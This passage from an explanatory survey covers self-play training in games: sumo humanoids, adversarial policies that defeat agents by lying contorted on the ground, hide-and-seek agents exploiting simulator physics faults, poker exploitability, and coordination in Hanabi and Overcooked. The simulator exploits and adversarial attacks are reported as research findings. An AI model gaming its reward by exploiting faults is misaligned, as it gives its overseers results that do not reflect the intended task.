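The shared archive beat the ordinary one, which suggests that variety among opponents matters as well as their age. Generalist also has more variety than a single population, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its lead came from the check against all 80 opponents. The paper tested only this one task, so the ranking may not hold in others.

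Even Generalist's best robots had weaknesses. One predator did well against most prey but spun harmlessly on the spot when it met one prey that moved back and forth.

### Wrestlers and kickers

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated two-legged "humanoids" and four-legged "ants" to compete in simple sports. In sumo, a player wins by knocking the other over or pushing it out of the ring. The other games were a penalty shoot-out, a race in which two players run towards opposite goals, and a game in which a blocker tries to stop a runner from crossing a line.

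The main fitness signal was 1,000 points for a win and −1,000 for a loss. An untrained humanoid can't stand up, so it would almost never win by chance and would have nothing to learn from. Bansal and colleagues therefore also rewarded basic skills such as standing and moving forward at first, and phased this reward out over roughly the first 10–15% of training. When they kept it throughout, sumo players learned only to stand and move to the centre of the ring, and kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of shooting. These agents lost clearly to agents trained with the reward phased out.

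The choice of opponents mattered too. When ants in the race game always trained against the newest version of their opponent, one side got far ahead early and the other never recovered. This resembles the loss of gradient in the number games, where a side that loses every contest has no signal to learn from.

To find out how far back the opponents should go, Bansal and colleagues trained sumo players with four different sampling windows. With a window of half the history, for example, an agent at version 1,000 would meet random opponents from versions 500 to 1,000. They then played the resulting agents against each other:

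| Training opponents | Humanoid's average win rate | Ant's average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Latest fifth of the history | 40% | 36% |
| Latest half of the history | 63% | 36% |
| Whole history | 35% | 50% |

The rates are low because many matches ended in draws. Training against only the latest version did worst for both bodies, but the best window differed. Bansal and colleagues suggest that early ants are still useful opponents because even random movements can be hard to handle in a small ring, whereas early humanoids fall over within a few steps. If so, sampling from a humanoid's whole history wastes games on opponents that would fall over anyway.

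This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also seem to have trained only one agent per window for each body, and they note that different random starting points often led to different behaviour, so some of the differences may be due to luck.

Agents that trained for a long time against one opponent became good at beating it but did worse against agents from other training runs. Bansal and colleagues then trained three agents together, each playing against current and past versions of all three. For humanoids, the best of these clearly beat the best of three agents that had trained separately. Training together made little difference for ants, perhaps because ants from different runs behaved much alike.

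Bansal and colleagues also tested a sumo-trained humanoid without an opponent, pushing it with simulated wind. In the weakest wind it stayed up for 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for an agent that had only learned to walk. In the strongest wind the averages were 123 and 95. Some of the balance learned in sumo therefore carried over, though the test doesn't measure how well the agent wrestles against unfamiliar opponents.

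### Broader sampling in badminton and wind farms

*ShuttleArena*, the badminton simulation, provides more recent evidence on broader sampling. Its table of results tests agents against 30 checkpoints, saved every 200,000 training steps, with 200 rallies per pairing. For a true win rate of 50%, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.07

A result of 55% could therefore easily come from two equally good players. Even if all the players were equal, about one cell in twenty would fall outside the margin by chance. In the table, some older checkpoints do better against later ones than a simple ranking would predict, but small deviations in single cells aren't good evidence of a cycle. Reducing the margin to three points would take over 1,000 rallies per pairing.

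The paper compares sampling methods using Elo-style ratings, which combine results from many pairings, across five independent training runs. Agents that mainly faced recent opponents stopped improving after about 3 million steps. From that point, a second branch of each run drew 70% of its opponents from a wider range of past checkpoints, still favoring newer ones, and its agents kept improving until about 5–6 million steps.

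This result supports broader sampling, but the second branch also played simple scripted players in 10% of games instead of 5%, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of older checkpoints. The ratings are also based on opponents from within the project, so they don't show how the agents would do against independently developed players.

The paper checks its agents' style of play against 4,055 rallies from professional matches. The shuttle landed in broadly similar parts of the court, but the agents played shorter rallies, recovered closer to the net, and aimed near the sidelines more often. The paper suggests that exact aiming and exploitation of the simulator may explain some of these differences.

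Training against older opponents doesn't always produce the most robust agent. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for two simulated turbines against an adversary that falsified its sensor readings. In one method, each new controller faced only the latest adversary. Some of these controllers could no longer handle ordinary sensor noise or even correct readings, but the best of them was the most robust in the comparison. In its worst test, it produced 8% more power than turbines without coordinated control, while another controller lost 39%.

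Quick and colleagues chose that controller by testing every version against all the adversaries from its own training method. They then compared it with the best controllers from the other methods. A training method that causes forgetting can still produce a good version partway through, but the designer needs a broad test to find it and may have to discard later versions. The result comes from a narrow range of wind conditions, with only five test cases per pairing.

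### Winning by falling over

Evolution found a weakness in the predator that spun on the spot by chance. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) deliberately looked for such weaknesses in the agents that Bansal and colleagues had released. They froze each agent, the *victim*, and trained an exploiter to beat it, using less than 3% as many training steps as the victim.

In the game between a runner and a blocker, a normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games. The exploiter stopped it in 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

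The runner's network receives the position of the blocker's joints as part of its input. To test whether this information was causing the falls, Gleave and colleagues replaced it with a fixed, typical starting position. The network could still detect contact with the blocker but no longer received its actual position.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the "blind" runner |
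|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Exploiter | 86% | 1% |

The blinded runner did worse against a normal blocker but almost never lost to the exploiter. The exploiter's wins therefore depended on the runner seeing it. It was useless as a blocker, since a runner that ignored it could cross the line.

Unfamiliar observations alone weren't enough to defeat the runner. Blockers that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of games, although they also looked quite unlike a trained blocker. The runner had also trained against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent, some of which could presumably hardly stand. The exploiter had found particular positions that made the runner act badly, and normal opponents had no reason to take them up.

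The attack worked less well in sumo, where a player that falls over loses. The exploiter knelt in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. But exploiters won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less than the best normal opponents did. Gleave and colleagues had changed the rules so that a player could win if its opponent fell without contact, which had originally counted as a draw.

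Ants were much harder to exploit than humanoids. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the ant having fewer joint positions with which to influence what its opponent sees (15, compared with 24 for a humanoid). However, four legs also make an ant more stable, and the experiment did not vary stability and the number of joint positions separately.

Training the runner further against the exploiter cut the exploiter's win rate to about 10%, but the runner then forgot how to play against the normal blocker. Training against both opponents reduced the forgetting, though the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from just under half. Gleave and colleagues then trained new exploiters against the retrained runners, and these exploiters won at least as often as the first had. They had to lie in the runner's way and trip it, which suggests that the extra training had removed some of the runner's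 weakness to strange postures.

*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that such attacks can also work on victims the attacker never trained against. An attacker may therefore not need access to the agent it wants to beat, and separately trained agents may share weaknesses.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena with walls, boxes and ramps. Agents could move objects and lock them in place, and the hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. At each step after that, the hiders received 1 point if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. A single network controlled the agents on both teams.

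Six strategies appeared one after another:

| Episodes of training | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter |
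| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build a shelter |

Varied surroundings were important for this progression. The agents reached only four stages without walls, and only two when Baker and colleagues also fixed the team sizes. Training against a changing opponent therefore wasn't enough by itself to produce new strategies.

Box surfing surprised the researchers, who had expected the locked ramps to be the last stage. It works because the simulator lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, so an agent that grips the box underneath it moves the box too. The reward depended only on who could see whom, so training reinforced box surfing like any other successful move. The hiders' final strategy was a defence against it.

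Packt Hub lists other exploits from the project. Hiders used faults in the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena, and seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a ramp from the right angle. The other team can learn to counter such tricks through more self-play, but that training can't show that the tricks would fail outside the simulator.

Baker and colleagues note that, as in other self-play, the reward couldn't show whether the agents were improving. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock every box, probably because small teams didn't have time to lock them all. Elo ratings can show whether new versions beat old ones, but not whether the agents have learned a new skill or refined an old one.

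They therefore added five tests outside the game. After some further training on each task, they compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents trained from scratch and with agents that had earlier received rewards for exploring unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks:

- locking a box and returning to the starting point
- locking several boxes in an unknown order
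- placing boxes on marked sites.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than the exploring agents at remembering how many boxes had moved behind each wall. They also learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, although building shelters was one of the main things they had done in training.

Baker and colleagues also tested agents from each of the six stages. The agents improved throughout at locking a box and returning, and those from the last stage did 20% better than those from the first. Counting was best in the first stage and then got worse. On the two building tasks, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as later ones.

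The new strategies worked within the game, but these tests detected little general skill with objects. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, suggests that the skills were too entangled with the rest of the agents' behaviour to transfer without more training. Resetting the last layer of each network before training on the new tasks may also have contributed to the poor transfer.

A physical robot is a different outside test, since tricks that exploit simulator faults should fail on it. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (September 2026) announced that a humanoid robot had learned to play soccer by playing recent versions of itself in simulation, with scoring as its only objective. According to the company, the training covered 140 years of simulated play and taught the robot to dribble, shield the ball and tackle. Skild AI then moved the program to a real robot and published a video of a match.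 The video suggests that at least some of the behaviour works outside the simulator, but the announcement gives no success rates or results against independently trained robots.

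## Poker: measuring an agent by its worst case instead of its rivals

When researchers train an opponent to attack an agent, they learn how much that particular opponent can win. Poker researchers wanted to know how much the best possible opponent could win. In symbols, the agent's exploitability is

expl(π) = max u(π′, π) − v, with the maximum taken over all opponents π′

Here u(π′, π) is the average amount that π′ wins from agent π, and v is what the opponent would win if both sides played an equilibrium. If the players alternate seats, v is zero.

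A rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

| Opponent always plays | Opponent wins | Opponent loses | Opponent's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Paper | 40% | 30% | +0.1 |
| Scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

The player's exploitability is 0.1. There is no need to check opponents who mix their moves, because a mixture earns an average of the three numbers in the last column.

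Matches can easily miss this weakness. The player breaks even against a copy of itself, against someone who always plays rock, and against an equilibrium player, who chooses each move a third of the time. The equilibrium player also breaks even against someone who always plays rock, even though always playing rock has an exploitability of 1. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) use a similar example in *DeepStack* to explain why they don't judge poker programs by matches alone.

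### Hidden cards and bluffing

In chess, a player can look for the best move in a position without knowing the opponent's habits. In poker, the best move depends on which cards the opponent probably holds. A player has to infer those cards from the opponent's bets, and the inference depends on how the opponent plays each hand.

A simplified version of Kuhn poker, a three-card game from 1950, shows why this requires random play. Two players, a bettor and a caller, each put one chip in the pot. The bettor gets a king or a jack with equal probability, and the caller has the queen. The bettor can bet one more chip or show the cards immediately. The caller can match a bet or fold. The bettor always bets with a king, and bluffs with a fraction b of jacks.

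If the caller always calls, the bettor wins 2 chips with a king, loses 2 when bluffing with a jack and loses 1 with any other jack, for an average win of (1 − b)/2. If the caller always folds, the bettor wins b on average. The two averages are equal when b is one third, and the bettor then wins a third of a chip on average whatever the caller does.

| Share of jacks that bluff | Bettor's average if the caller always calls | Bettor's average if the caller always folds | Exploitability |
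|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

Training against the latest opponent produces a cycle here. If the bettor never bluffs, the caller learns to fold. The bettor then learns to bluff every time, so the caller learns to call, and the bettor stops bluffing again.

### Competitions whose winner depended on the field

For years, poker programs competed in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which chose winners in two ways. According to Carnegie Mellon University, whose programs took part, the "total bankroll" winner was the program with the largest total winnings. The "instant run-off" removed the program with the lowest total in each round until one was left.

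For example, suppose A beats B by 10 chips, A beats a weak program C by 100, and B beats C by 300. B has the highest total, 290 to A's 110, but A wins the run-off because C is eliminated first and A then beats B. The University of Alberta's Computer Poker Research Group (2010) listed PULPO as the bankroll winner and Rockhopper as the run-off winner of the 2010 contest for two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. No program finished in the top three under both rules, although the Alberta group had entered a different version for each.

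Limit hold'em has about 10^14 decision points, few enough for an exact calculation. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) describes a way to find a best response, often without going through the whole game tree. Moravčík and colleagues report that match results in this game had no discernible relationship to exploitability. For example, a program called Polaris beat professionals in 2008 but later turned out to be exploitable, according to course slides from Swarthmore College.

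### Local best response

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their remaining chips, and the two-player game has over 10^160 decision points. Nobody can calculate an exact best response in a game that large. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, therefore built a simple attacker called *local best response*, or LBR. It needs access to the probabilities with which the program it attacks would take each action with each hand. It then plays ordinary hands of poker as follows:

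1. At the start of a hand, treat every pair of cards that the program could hold as equally likely.
2. After each of the program's actions, multiply the probability of each pair by the program's chance of taking that action with it. Rescale the results so that they add up to one.
3. Estimate the value of calling and of several bet sizes, assuming that nobody bets again afterwards.
4. Take the action with the highest value, or fold if no value is positive.

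When there is no bet to match, the estimated value of betting a chips into a pot of P chips is

f·P + (1 − f)·[w·(P + a) − (1 − w)·a]

Here f is the chance that the program folds at once, and w is LBR's chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. Suppose the pot is 10 chips and LBR wins 30% of the time if nobody bets, so checking is worth 3 chips. If LBR bets 10 chips, the program folds 60% of its hands, and LBR wins only 15% of the time against the rest. The bet is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.15 × 20 − 0.85 × 10) = 3.8 chips, so LBR bets.

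LBR only makes legal moves, so on average it can't win more than the best possible opponent would. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability, apart from sampling error.

Poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. In each hand, one of the two players makes a forced bet called the big blind and the other makes one half as large, and they swap roles for the next hand. A player who always folds therefore loses an average of 750 thousandths per hand, while professionals aim to win at least 50.

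| Program | Largest average loss to LBR |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 3,302 |
| Always folding | 750 |

Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 competition, yet both lost more than four times as much to LBR as they would have lost by folding every hand. Even when Lisý and Bowling let LBR only call or fold, it won between 407 and 1,048 from the four programs. In the competition, the matches between the top three programs all ended with margins below 24. Slumbot beat Act1, but LBR won about 700 more from Slumbot, which suggests that Slumbot was more exploitable, although lower bounds can't prove it.

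These programs had prepared by solving a smaller version of the game, which grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. Lisý and Bowling traced most of the losses to the grouping of hands, because LBR still won heavily when it used only those bet sizes.

LBR's own play was far from perfect. It won only 763 from Slumbot when it could choose among 56 bet sizes from the start, but 3,763 when Lisý and Bowling made it call through the first two betting rounds. LBR looks only one action ahead, so it bets too much early and makes the program fold before the pot has grown.

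### DeepStack under the same test

Each time DeepStack has to act, it works out a strategy for the rest of the betting round from the actual cards and pot, rather than preparing a full strategy in advance. A neural network, trained on millions of randomly generated poker situations, estimates the value of play after that round. LBR lost to DeepStack under all four settings that Moravčík and colleagues tried, by 383 to 775 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

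DeepStack may still have weaknesses that LBR missed. Lisý and Bowling had tested LBR against a program that didn't group hands but considered only two bet sizes. LBR lost 536 when limited to those sizes, although a true best response with the same limit would have won 90. When allowed 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, LBR won 2,403. DeepStack held up against all 56 sizes, so it doesn't seem to share this flaw, but a better attacker might find another. Moravčík and colleagues leave open whether one exists. They also prove a limit on exploitability for an idealised DeepStack, but the proof doesn't cover the version they tested because that version considers only a few bet sizes when looking ahead.

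DeepStack also played 33 professionals in late 2016 and won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 44,852 hands. Of the eleven players who completed all 3,000 of their hands, it beat ten by a statistically significant margin. This is strong evidence of skill against people, but the players had only four weeks to look for weaknesses and couldn't see its action probabilities, which LBR could.

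### Learning from regret

DeepStack and the competition programs all use *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), a form of self-play whose fitness signal is regret rather than win rate. The *regret* for an action is how much more the player would have won by always taking that action, added up over all rounds so far. A common rule is to choose each action with probability proportional to its regret, ignoring actions whose regret is negative.

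For example, suppose a player chooses rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied, which is one point better, and scissors would have won, which is two points better. The regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors, so next time the player chooses paper with probability one third and scissors with probability two thirds.

In poker, CFR keeps separate regrets for every situation a player can tell apart by their own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. It weights each result by how likely the cards and the opponent's play are to lead to that situation, as if the player had been trying to get there. It can therefore improve play even in situations the player's current strategy avoids, where an ordinary win rate exerts no selection pressure.

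As with fictitious play, the average of all the strategies so far approaches an equilibrium in two-player games with opposed interests, so programs normally play that average.

Averaging the strategies from ordinary self-play isn't enough. In the bluffing game, a bettor who trains only against the latest caller spends half the time always bluffing and half never bluffing. The average strategy bluffs with half of all jacks, which has an exploitability of 1/12. To learn to bluff with one third of jacks, the bettor has to take past play into account during training. CFR does this by adding up regrets, and fictitious play by responding to the opponent's average strategy.

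### Neural fictitious self-play

Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, adapted fictitious play to neural networks. In *neural fictitious self-play*, each agent has two networks:

- The best-response network learns by trial and error which actions win most against the other agents.
- The average network learns to imitate what the agent's best-response network has done over the whole of training.

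In the main experiments, agents used the average network in 90% of games and the best-response network in the other 10%. Opponents therefore mostly faced the average network, whose behaviour changes slowly, while the best-response games supplied new examples for the average network to imitate.

Heinrich and Silver tested this on Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with a six-card deck, and exploitability fell to 0.06. With DQN, a standard learning algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimated value, exploitability didn't approach zero. They also trained a separate network to imitate DQN's average behaviour, but that didn't approach an equilibrium either. The memory of past behaviour had to cover the whole of training. When they kept only recent examples, learning became unstable and exploitability rose.

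In full limit hold'em, the method was tested only in matches. The agent lost to the three best programs from the 2014 competition by 14, 17 and 52 thousandths of a big blind per hand. This was a good result for a method that used no expert knowledge of poker, but it doesn't show how exploitable the agent was.

Exploitability can also serve as the fitness signal. In *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent*, Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues (2019) train each player against its worst-case opponent. They prove that exploitability approaches zero, and in four benchmark games the method improved about as fast as CFR. However, training needs a new worst-case opponent whenever the player changes.

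### The 2025 re-evaluation

By the 2020s, many researchers believed that ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play didn't work in games with hidden information. They developed dozens of methods based on fictitious play, CFR, and PSRO, which trains new agents against a mixture of old ones. It was hard to tell which worked best, because researchers usually measured exploitability only in very small games such as Leduc, where players can face just 936 distinct situations, and relied on matches in larger games.

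Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, wrote software that calculates exact exploitability in five games with between 6 and 27 million such situations. One is a version of liar's dice, and the other four are two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's pieces. The calculation takes about 30 to 90 seconds.

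They used it to compare seven algorithms over 7,000 training runs. Three were *policy gradient* methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that led to better results. These included PPO, a standard method that many earlier papers had used as a weak baseline. The three policy gradient methods performed about equally well, and none of the other four outperformed them. Neural fictitious self-play came close in a few cases, but PSRO mostly did badly. In one version of tic-tac-toe, PSRO's median exploitability over 50 settings was 0.99, so a best response would have won nearly every game.

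Why did such simple methods work? One of the three, magnetic mirror descent, chooses each new strategy π to maximise

expected payoff − α·KL(π, ρ) − (1/η)·KL(π, π_t)

KL measures how much two strategies differ, ρ is usually the strategy of choosing at random, and π_t is the current strategy. The second term pulls the agent towards random play, and the third limits how much the strategy changes at each step. PPO has similar features, including a bonus for *entropy*, or randomness.

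The pull towards random play probably matters because it weakens cycles. In the disc game, for example, a small pull towards the centre at each step would turn self-play's circles into an inward spiral. In Rudolph and colleagues' runs, the best entropy settings were between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries use defaults between 0 and 0.01. Earlier studies may therefore have tested PPO with too little randomness. But a constant pull can also keep the agent slightly away from an equilibrium that isn't itself random play.

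These results are evidence against the belief that self-play needs an explicit average over past strategies when players have hidden information. Exploitability still depended heavily on the entropy setting, so the results don't show that self-play works without any safeguard. They are also consistent with Heinrich and Silver's result for DQN, which always picks the same action in the same situation and so can't bluff one time in three when it holds a jack.

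Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have settled the question. Four of their five games are similar, and they tested only the original versions of neural fictitious self-play and PSRO. They stopped each run after 10 million steps, although preliminary experiments suggested that all the methods would still be improving at that point. This limit probably hurts methods that must train many best responses in sequence. Fictitious play converged slowly even with exact calculations. After 512 rounds, its exploitability was still between 0.10 and 0.29 in three of the board games, compared with about 0.001 or less for a modern version of CFR.

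### What exploitability can't tell you

Researchers still cannot compute exact exploitability in games as large as no-limit hold'em. They have to rely on attackers such as local best response (LBR), and these give only lower bounds.

Low exploitability also doesn't mean that an agent wins as much as possible from weak players. In the bluffing game, the equilibrium bettor wins a third of a chip from everyone. A bettor who always bluffs wins a whole chip from a caller who always folds, and a bettor who never bluffs wins half a chip from a caller who never folds. *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, by Ganzfried and Sandholm, describes a program that tries to get some of this extra profit. It starts with an equilibrium strategy, tracks how often the opponent takes each action, and adapts to exploit patterns in that play. An opponent who notices this can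 change tactics and exploit the program in turn.

The guarantee also weakens with more than two players. In a two-player game with opposed interests, an equilibrium player's average result can't fall below the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. Suppose instead that three players each choose heads or tails, and a player who chooses differently from the other two pays each of them a chip. Everyone choosing at random is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing heads. But if two players always choose heads and the third chooses at random, the third pays two chips half the time and loses an average of one chip per game, even though each player is following a strategy from one of the two equilibria.

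## Hanabi, Overcooked and Diplomacy: agents that cooperate only with their own kind

In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent's mistake can't hurt an agent that plays an equilibrium strategy, but in a cooperative game, one player's mistake lowers the score for both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent expects the human to play perfectly and aims for 8 points, but both get only 1 when the human makes a mistake.

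In cooperative self-play, the fitness signal is the team's score, and the agent's partner is a copy of itself. Training therefore reinforces any habit that works between the two copies, whether or not anyone else would understand it. No opponent disrupts the habit, and once the copies have settled on a convention, neither gains by switching to another on its own.

### Ten levers

*“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple game to explain the problem. Two players each choose one of ten identical levers without communicating. They get 1 point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise.

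Suppose an agent starts training with an 11% chance of choosing lever 7 and about a 9.9% chance of choosing each of the others. Choosing lever 7 matches its copy's choice slightly more often, so training makes both copies choose it more, which makes a match on lever 7 even more likely. Eventually they always choose lever 7 and score 100%. In another training run, a different lever happens to start ahead, and the copies settle on that one.

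*Cross-play* pairs agents from separate training runs. If p_i and q_i are the probabilities that agents from two runs choose lever i, the expected scores are

self-play: Σ p_i²

cross-play: Σ p_i·q_i

Each run is equally likely to settle on any of the ten levers, so p_i and q_i both average one tenth over many runs. The average cross-play score therefore stays at 10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 10%, throughout training, while the self-play score climbs from 10% to 100%.

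Now suppose one lever pays only 0.9. Agents trained by self-play learn to avoid it, and agents from two separate runs then pick the same lever one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would score much higher by picking the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one both can single out.

*Other-play*, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, finds this solution by training the agent π to maximise

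E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))], with φ drawn at random from the game's symmetries

J is the team's expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the strategy, and each symmetry φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. Here, φ shuffles the names of the nine levers that pay 1 point. An agent that always chooses lever 7 now matches its partner's choice only one time in nine, even though the partner is a copy. In Hu and colleagues' 30-run experiment, other-play agents scored 0.9 both with themselves and with agents from other runs.

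### Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a perfect score of 25. Players can see each other's cards but not their own. They have a limited supply of hints, each of which points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. The game ends early after three wrong plays.

Hints are scarce, so good teams give them extra meanings that the rules don't specify. Hu and colleagues applied other-play by randomly relabelling the colours for each player separately in every training game. A convention such as "a red hint means play your newest card" then stops working, because the partner may see the hint as blue.

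The researchers added other-play to two versions of SAD, an existing self-play method. One version also trained agents to predict whether each of their own cards was safe to play or discard. The researchers trained twelve agents for each version with other-play and twelve without it, using different random starting points and network designs, and paired the agents within each group of twelve.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
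|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so comparing them doesn't show that one method produces agents that can hardly play with each other. In one mismatched pair, an agent gave a colour hint to make its partner discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second.

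Card prediction was meant to help agents learn the game, but it improved cross-play more than other-play did. Hu and colleagues think predicting cards encourages agents to act on what they know about their own hands. Other-play also leaves some arbitrary conventions intact, because it removes only those that depend on a symmetry the designer has listed. One agent trained with other-play used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works when the colours are relabelled.

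Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with their best other-play agent and one with a published self-play agent. Teams kept their points even if wrong plays ended the game early.

| Partner | Average score with people | Games lost through wrong plays |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 9.15 | 85% |
| Other-play agent | 15.75 | 45% |

The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 shuffled decks and tied on two. This is good evidence that it was easier to play with, though the test was small and used only one agent of each kind.

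The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random starting point. That is close to the other-play agents' average of about 22, but the self-play agent did far worse with people. Agents from separate runs of the same program can share conventions because they share a network design and training settings. High cross-play scores therefore don't guarantee that an agent will cooperate well with unfamiliar partners. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines how well coordination methods hold up when implementations differ.

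### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested coordination in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The cooks can block each other.

The researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens, with about 16 usable games per kitchen. They split the recordings in half and trained a network on each half to imitate the players, a method called *behaviour cloning*. They used one clone as a training partner and kept the other, the "proxy human", for testing.

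Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the proxy human, often no better than a clone would have done in their place. Some of the loss was unavoidable, because the proxy human played worse than the agents. To measure how much, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent directly with the proxy human. It scored far higher with that partner than the self-play agents did, so most of their difficulty was in coordination. Agents trained with the first clone came closer to its score.

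The self-play agents had habits that caused trouble. In one kitchen with two pots, they used only the top pot and waited for its soup while their partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everyone would go in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

Each of sixty people then played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the agents trained with a clone scored higher than both the self-play agents and the agents trained in a small population. In the other two, they scored about the same as the better of those two types. Overall, the difference was statistically significant but smaller than with the proxy human. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the proxy human couldn't do.

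The result also depends somewhat on which games are included. The researchers left out 41 games that were incomplete or in which people didn't seem to be cooperating, often because they were testing how the agent would react. With the uncooperative games added back, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

### Many kitchens instead of many partners

The agents trained with a clone may have benefited from learning about people, or just from experiencing more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues thought the first explanation more likely, but suggested testing this by training one agent in many different kitchens, where self-play might force it to learn more general ways of cooperating.

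In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained an Overcooked agent only with copies of itself, but gave it new kitchens throughout training. The kitchens came from a program that can generate about 10^17 solvable layouts, and they never included the five standard ones. This variety should favor habits that are useful in almost any kitchen, such as getting out of a partner's way, over habits like "always use the top pot", which is useless in a kitchen without a top pot.

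They compared it with three methods that trained in a single kitchen:

- ordinary self-play
- *fictitious co-play*, which trains an agent with many separately trained partners and their old checkpoints
- E3T, which makes the partner's moves partly random and trains the agent to predict them.

In cross-play on the five standard kitchens, the agent trained in many kitchens did better than all three, although it had not trained in those kitchens. In 100 other new kitchens, fictitious co-play and E3T scored zero.

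Eighty people then played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. The many-kitchen agent scored significantly more with them than fictitious co-play did, but less than E3T, which had trained in the kitchen used for the test. People still rated the many-kitchen agent more adaptable and less frustrating, and collided with it less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agent sometimes lost points by adapting to people who were playing badly.

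These results weaken the claim that self-play can't prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners. The agent's copies still share every habit, but some arbitrary habits don't work well when the task varies. Variety probably helps less when a convention, such as the meaning of a hint in Hanabi, works equally well in every version of the task.

### Diplomacy

Diplomacy mixes cooperation and competition. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, each trying to control 18 of its 34 supply centres. They reveal their orders at the same time. Players often need each other's support to make progress, and a supporting order works only if it matches the move it supports. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to anticipate each other's orders.

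*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent developed at Facebook that learned entirely through self-play. On each turn, it looks for an approximate equilibrium among a set of promising orders, and its networks learn from the result. The fitness signal is the player's final score, which is 100% for a win. In a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of supply centres, divided by the sum of the squares for all players.

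DORA scored an average of 87% over 26 games against top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, or 78% after a correction for luck. An opponent trained specifically to beat DORA still won about 90% of the time.

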